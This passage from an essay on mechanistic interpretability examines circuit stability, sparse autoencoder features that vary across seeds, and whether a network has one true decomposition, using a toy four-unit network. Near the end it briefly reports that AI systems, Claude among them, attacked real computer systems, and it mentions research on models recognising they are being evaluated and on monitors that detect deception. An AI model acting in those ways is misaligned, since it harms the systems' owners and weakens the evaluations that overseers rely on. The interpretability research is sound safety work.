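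In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits from common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits from rarer words. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement did not consistently show this asymmetry, although the connections again transferred well between word-frequency bands. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from these results whether the model has several independent pathways or the search returns different parts of one.

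### Scoring components or connections

The result also depends on how researchers score a circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components, and the search keeps only one of these connections. Edge-level scoring preserves that connection and replaces the signal on the other two. Source-level scoring preserves all three because the head belongs to the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the universal core's accuracy in the largest model was about 0.12 with edge-level scoring and 0.97 with source-level scoring. In the smallest model, the increase was 0.22. Source-level scoring can therefore make an inadequate set of connections look almost complete, because it supplies connections that the search left out. These figures are for the core, so they don't show that every published circuit's score would rise by as much.

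### Where the two 2026 studies conflict

| | Li and Subramani | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parts compared | Heads and MLP layers, or neurons | Connections between heads and MLP layers |
| Main search method | EAP-IG and RelP | ACDC |
| What changes between searches | The prompt, the task | Word frequency, the sample of prompts |
| Main test | Remove the circuit from the model | Run the circuit with the rest overwritten |
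| Reading of low overlap | The circuit does not describe the task as a whole | The circuits can still do the same computation |

The studies seem to disagree about whether circuits of heads and layers are stable, but much of the disagreement comes from whether they count components or connections. Ten components can have up to 45 connections between them, so two searches can find the same components but different connections. In the Pythia models, the universal core made up 48% to 91% of the components in a circuit, even where most of the connections varied.

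The studies differ more seriously over what overlap means. Li and Subramani treat the low recurrence of neurons as a failure to characterise the task, but they do not test whether neurons found on one prompt would work on another. Such a test is needed because circuits with little overlap can perform equally well, as in the Pythia results. Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret their shared core as the mechanism for copying, but they do not remove it and measure the damage to unrelated tasks. Some of the core could be general machinery, like the MLP layers that recur across tasks in Llama, although it is unlikely that all of it is, given the copying heads.

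Findings about EAP-IG also conflict directly. When Bayat Makou and colleagues made EAP-IG circuits the same size as their ACDC circuits, accuracy in the four larger models was only 2% to 15%. In the largest model, EAP-IG needed five times as many connections to reach 60%, while ACDC reached 88% at the original size. This is hard to reconcile with EAP-IG's high rank in the benchmark, but the benchmark did not include ACDC, and it averages logit differences over many circuit sizes instead of counting correct answers at one small size. The low accuracy of these circuits does not undermine Li and Subramani's finding that removing the components they found damages the models, but it does make it risky to assume that those components would be enough to do the tasks.

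### Features learned from different seeds

Learned features add another source of variation, because researchers have to train them before searching for a circuit. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call the full list of features a dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

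Leask and colleagues moved features from larger autoencoder dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others duplicated information it already had, and helped only when they replaced similar features. The larger dictionaries were therefore more complete, but their features were not always simpler. When they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

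The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to combine separate features into one. Three colours and three shapes need six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each coloured shape, so that only one is active at a time. This is sparser, but it no longer represents colour and shape separately. Which dictionary is learned depends on size and sparsity, even if the network stays the same.

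Changing the random seed also changes the features. To compare two dictionaries, researchers look for pairs of features that point in nearly the same direction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as matched if its closest counterpart has a cosine similarity above 0.7. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched across seeds in dictionaries of 512 features, but only 54.5% did in dictionaries of 32,768. The larger dictionaries still had far more matched features, 17,856 compared with 470, along with many more unmatched ones. Barez and colleagues report that common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary.

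Features that fail to match can still contain the same information between them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that single unstable features rarely reappeared with a new seed, but that the space they spanned did. Four dimensions are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose one seed gives the four coordinate axes as features, and another gives

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

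Each new feature has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or $-0.5$ with every old one, so none would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same four-dimensional space.

Agreement between subspaces is informative only if they are much smaller than the activation space, since any two subspaces that each fill the whole space are identical. The subspaces in the study had relatively few dimensions, so the result is evidence that the autoencoders repeatedly find the same region of the activations. It gives no reason to prefer one seed's way of dividing that region into features. A circuit diagram with a separate node for each unstable feature would change with the seed, even though the network and its activations stayed the same.

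## Whether a network has one true decomposition

Two searches of the same network can return different circuits that perform equally well, and two sets of learned features can divide the same activations differently. Some researchers think this means they have not yet found the right decomposition, while others conclude that there is no single right one. The four-unit network is a useful check on both positions because we know how it works. $h_1$ and $h_2$ carry the signal, $h_3$ is an idle backup, and $h_4$ affects nothing. Any account of decomposition should therefore let us conclude that $h_3$ does not help to produce the output in the intact run.

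### A fixed target for explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a form of realism in which training leaves structure inside a network that an explanation can match or miss. Their "ur-explanation" is an ideal explanation of the network's behaviour on some set of inputs, stated in terms of what the network has learned to represent and what it computes from those representations. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the activations $s_i$ it gives for each layer $i$ are close to the network's real activations $x_i$. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation's outputs match the network's.

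This definition correctly rejects an explanation in which $h_3$ passes on the input, because that explanation gives $h_3$ the value 1 when the input is 1, but its real value is 0. The definition is less helpful with $h_4$, since an explanation that lists "$h_4$ copies the input" as a step matches the activations perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can exclude $h_4$ with a separate condition that an activation represents something only if the network uses the information it carries.

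Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known defence of scientific realism to argue that networks contain something for explanations to match. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks' accurate predictions on new data would likewise be a miracle if nothing inside the networks corresponded to the structure of the world. By the same reasoning, they conclude that an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it accurately predicts a network's activations at every layer and its representations pass causal tests.

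They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but the argument gives little support for this. An explanation's success is a reason to think it approximately true, and two explanations can both be true if they describe the network at different levels of detail. A successful explanation can also be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and each produced an apparently valid explanation of the same model. Their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent, so at least one was wrong.

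Their remedy is to compare rival explanations by qualities that tend to indicate truth, such as simplicity and success on new data. One such quality is being "hard to vary". If $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity, $E$ is hard to vary when no small edit raises

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E).$$

Suppose an explanation takes 10 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, it scores $-2 - 10 = -12$. Adding an exception that takes 3 more bits and raises the probability to 1/2 lowers the score to $-1 - 13 = -14$, so the exception isn't worth adding. This is a sensible way to discourage patching a bad explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will come out best. Two very different explanations can both be hard to vary, because the test compares each one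 only with slight variations of itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently.

Their realism also leaves room for choice. A complete record of a run's activations would be perfectly faithful but far too long to be illuminating, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best choice depends on the reader's concepts and purposes, even though the thing being described stays the same. For example, guaranteeing that a critical system is safe may require much more precision than steering it roughly.

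### Several correct descriptions

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject what they call the assumption of the One True Decomposition. Their best argument comes from biology, where mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. One explanation may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both are mechanistic, and neither is more real. Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders, which split features more or less finely depending on the experimenter's settings. They argue that this variation is a problem only if there is one correct set of features. They propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect the best choice to depend on the goal, for example controlling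 a model's outputs or detecting deception.

Usefulness may be too low a standard for a correct decomposition. A circuit of $h_3$ alone predicts every output of the four-unit network and is simpler than the circuit of $h_1$ and $h_2$. Anyone who wants to predict how the network would behave after damage also needs to know about $h_3$. If every useful decomposition is correct, the circuit of $h_3$ alone seems to be as correct as the circuit of the units that actually produce the output.

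Williams and colleagues still want explanations to describe causal structure, so they can give a good reply. A researcher's purpose determines which question to ask, but the answer still depends on the network. The table lists several descriptions of the network when the input is 1.

| Description | True of the intact run? |
|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ each add 1 to the sum | Yes |
| The pair $h_1$ and $h_2$ adds 2 to the sum | Yes |
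| The whole hidden layer adds 2 to the sum | Yes |
| $h_3$ adds 1 to the sum | No, it adds 0 |
| $h_3$ would add 1 if somebody removed $h_1$ and $h_2$ | This describes a different run |

The first three rows describe the same events at different levels of detail, and the coarser descriptions follow from the finer ones. Regrouping cannot change $h_3$'s contribution from 0 to 1. A network can therefore have many correct descriptions even if some subnetworks that could produce the behaviour do not actually produce it.

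Pluralists must accept that some correct descriptions are too coarse to answer the question. The third row is true but does not show which units in the layer are idle. To learn about $h_3$, a researcher needs a description in which $h_3$ appears separately.

Williams and colleagues also think that researchers use behaviour too little as evidence about mechanisms. They recommend looking for unusual cases and patterns of error characteristic of a particular algorithm. The weight-sparse models' failure to close long nested lists of brackets is a good example. Behavioural evidence would not help with the four-unit network, which gives the same answers on both inputs whichever of its first three units carries the signal.

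### One algorithm in different circuits

One compromise is to identify the mechanism with the algorithm that the competing circuits share. Two subgraphs of a network might carry out the same algorithm with different components, just as two computers can run the same program on different chips. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms in language-model circuits stay relatively consistent across training and model sizes, even when the components implementing them change. If so, a search that returns different connections each time may still be finding the same mechanism.

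This view needs an account of what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes, under the slogan "no computation without abstraction", that a network carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. A researcher may first redescribe the network's variables in any reversible way.

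The paper uses two small circuits to show how permissive this condition is. Both solve the hierarchical equality task for four binary inputs. The first circuit uses variables $B_1$ and $B_2$ to store whether each pair of inputs matches, then compares them. The second uses $D_1$ to store whether the first pair matches, computes the final answer in $D_2$ directly from all four inputs, and copies $D_2$ to the output. No later step reads $D_1$, and no single variable stores whether the second pair matches.

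| First pair matches ($D_1$) | Second pair matches | Final answer ($D_2$) | Is $D_1$ equal to $D_2$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

The last column always agrees with the second, so a researcher can recover $B_2$ by checking whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. Intervening on the recovered variables is more complicated. To imitate setting $B_1$ to 1, the researcher has to fix $D_1$ at 1 and rewire $D_2$ to check only the second pair. If such operations are allowed, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm, even though $D_1$ has no more influence on the output than $h_4$ does.

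*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* acknowledges the intuition that the second circuit does not really use this algorithm. It still tentatively treats the condition as sufficient for implementation, because the redescription provides a genuine way to control the circuit. However, the redescription may not help predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by this algorithm should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. The paper cites work on language models in which variables located with linear maps helped predict behaviour on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency. A contrived redescription is less likely to help with new inputs, because it has little to do with how the system handles them.

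In the four-unit network, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ each carry out the same algorithm when isolated: they copy the input. If the mechanism is whatever the sufficient circuits share, then $h_3$ carries it out as well as the other two do. Testing new inputs helps to some extent. With an input of 0.3, the intact network would output 1, because $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$ is above the threshold of 0.5. Any one of the three units alone would supply only 0.3, so the output would be 0. This rules out all three single-unit circuits and favours the pair $h_1$ and $h_2$. But adding $h_3$ to the pair doesn't change the output, so this test can't exclude $h_3$. Deciding which parts carry out the algorithm in the intact run still requires looking at their activations in that run.

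### Choosing the shortest decomposition

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a way to choose between decompositions of the same network. They separate a model's syntax, which is a diagram of its parts and how they connect, from its semantics, which is what each part computes. An interpretation explains the parts in human terms. The explanation that a part receives because of its place in the diagram must agree with the one it receives because of what it computes. If $F$ assigns each part its function, $I_S$ explains the parts of the diagram and $I_C$ explains functions, this requirement is

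$$I_S = I_C \circ F.$$

An interpretation can meet this condition and still be useless, for example if it describes every part as "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone could reconstruct each part's function from its explanation, to within a chosen error. Among the interpretations that meet this standard, they prefer the one with the shortest total description, which covers the diagram, the functions of its parts, and how those functions relate to human concepts.

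Gauderis and colleagues use "refinement" to mean redrawing the diagram without changing what the model computes. Suppose that splitting one complicated part into several simple ones saves 20 bits in describing functions but adds 8 bits of wiring, for a net saving of 12 bits. The new diagram then gives a shorter explanation overall if interpreting the simpler parts takes fewer than 12 extra bits. Gauderis and colleagues also expect shorter descriptions to be easier to understand, because they assume that the regularities a successful model exploits are often ones that people can grasp. They acknowledge this assumption and say that none of their formal results depends on it.

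The table compares the lengths of four descriptions of the four-unit network, to show what happens if a researcher looks only for the shortest one. It counts one for each hidden unit and one for each connection with a non-zero weight. This count is crude, and much simpler than the measure that Gauderis and colleagues define. All four descriptions give the right output on both inputs.

| Units kept | Hidden units | Connections | Total | Do the units have their values from the intact run? |
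|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 9 | 13 | yes |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 2 | 4 | 6 | yes |
| $h_1$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | no |

The idle unit ties for the shortest description, and its description is shorter than that of the pair that produces the output. So if an explanation only has to match the network's outputs, choosing the shortest one is a poor way to find what operates in the network. Strict refinement requires every part of the old diagram to keep its function in the new one, so $h_3$ would still have a counterpart. Gauderis and colleagues expect people to use a relaxed version in practice, which only requires the whole diagram to keep roughly the same function, as in the table.

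Gauderis and colleagues' requirement about reconstructing each part does better, because the researcher chooses which values to measure the error on. In intact runs, $h_3$ always returns 0, so a short and accurate explanation is that it does nothing. If the researcher includes runs in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ are missing, the explanation must also cover how $h_3$ behaves as a backup. The requirement therefore allows $h_3$ to be called idle only if the researcher specifies that the question concerns intact runs.

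### Behaviour that survives the loss of its parts

Self-repair has led to a more sceptical view. After a researcher removes some of a language model's parts, the model can often produce nearly the same output by another route. This seems to be a version, within a single network, of what philosophers call multiple realisability, where different physical arrangements can produce the same state. Pain is a standard example, since people and octopuses may both feel it despite their very different nervous systems. The sceptic argues that if a network can reroute its computation, a behaviour does not belong to any particular set of parts, and explanations in terms of parts are limited in what they can tell us.

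The conclusion is too strong if it concerns what happens in a single run. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle, her rock is the cause even if Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, $h_3$ may be able to produce the output after $h_1$ and $h_2$ are removed, but that does not make it unclear which units produced the output before. The evidence for self-repair also depends on measuring what particular components contribute before and after an ablation, and researchers could not find a change in those contributions if there were no fact about what each component contributed.

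The sceptic has a better argument about control. If a model can produce a harmful behaviour in more than one way, researchers can correctly identify the components that produced it, disable them, and still fail to stop it. In the four-unit network, keeping the output at 0 requires disabling $h_3$ as well as the two working units. Multiple realisation therefore limits the uses of an explanation of one run, but it doesn't make the explanation false.

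### Prediction and control as the aim

Some researchers no longer aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to solve problems that suit its skills and are directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and it uses empirical feedback to judge its progress. A talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recommends tasks that researchers can test on today's models. Its opening example is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being evaluated.

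Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the weight-sparse transformers, defends the more ambitious programme. In the long term, he hopes to find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to still apply as models change. Nanda accepts partial understanding if it works on a real problem, but Gao thinks it may not carry over to the next model.

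Over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team has also given more weight to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main project used to be a long-term attempt to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have behaved in unwanted ways, including by attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to find out why.

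These changes are evidence of what the teams think is worth doing now, not of whether networks have a unique decomposition. Pragmatists don't need to answer that question, because a monitor that reliably detects deception is useful even if several different sets of features would work equally well. The best objection to pragmatism is that a method can perform well on a test for reasons that don't hold elsewhere, and it is hard to tell when that will happen without some understanding of the mechanism. Pragmatists can reply that proposed mechanisms often fail on new inputs too, so both kinds of research need the same testing.

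Neither programme automatically gives the right answer about $h_3$. Gao's standard requires a circuit to be necessary and sufficient, which in the four-unit network means $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ together. A pragmatist who wants to suppress the behaviour would list the same three units. That list works for suppression, but it wrongly includes $h_3$ if the question is which units produced the output.

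Pragmatists sometimes have to answer that question as well. According to Lindsey, investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in the context drove its decision. These questions are about a particular run, so a component that would have caused the same action under other circumstances is not the cause an investigator is looking for. The investigator needs to distinguish components that were operating from those that only could have been, but doesn't need a complete or unique decomposition of the model.

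### From information to organisation

Part of the disagreement arises because people expect one kind of experiment to establish several different things. Hu and colleagues propose separating these inferences, starting with the choice of which unit to study. The unit could be a neuron, an attention head or a pattern across many neurons, and they recommend treating the choice as a hypothesis that later evidence may overturn. In the brain's prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read task variables from a population's activity after excluding every neuron individually selective for them, so a study of only the selective neurons would have missed this.

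Showing that a system contains information does not show that the system uses it. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. An intervention can show that a system depends on a part without showing what the part does. To find out what it does, Hu and colleagues advise stating the proposed operation in advance and predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay about the same.

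Knowing what each part of a mechanism does doesn't establish how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neurons on both sides of a region of the motor cortex showed activity that predicted the coming movement. The two sides might have maintained this activity independently or redundantly, or each might have needed the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Comparing these interventions suggested that redundancy was part of the mechanism's organisation, since either side could maintain the activity and the connection between them allowed one to restore the other.

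In the four-unit network, denoising identifies $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the units whose information the network uses, but it does not show how they relate to $h_3$. An experimenter could find out by removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately and then together while recording $h_3$, which switches on only when both are missing. Although $h_3$ contributes nothing to the output when no units are removed, a full account of the network's organisation would therefore include it and state that either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone is enough to keep it at zero.
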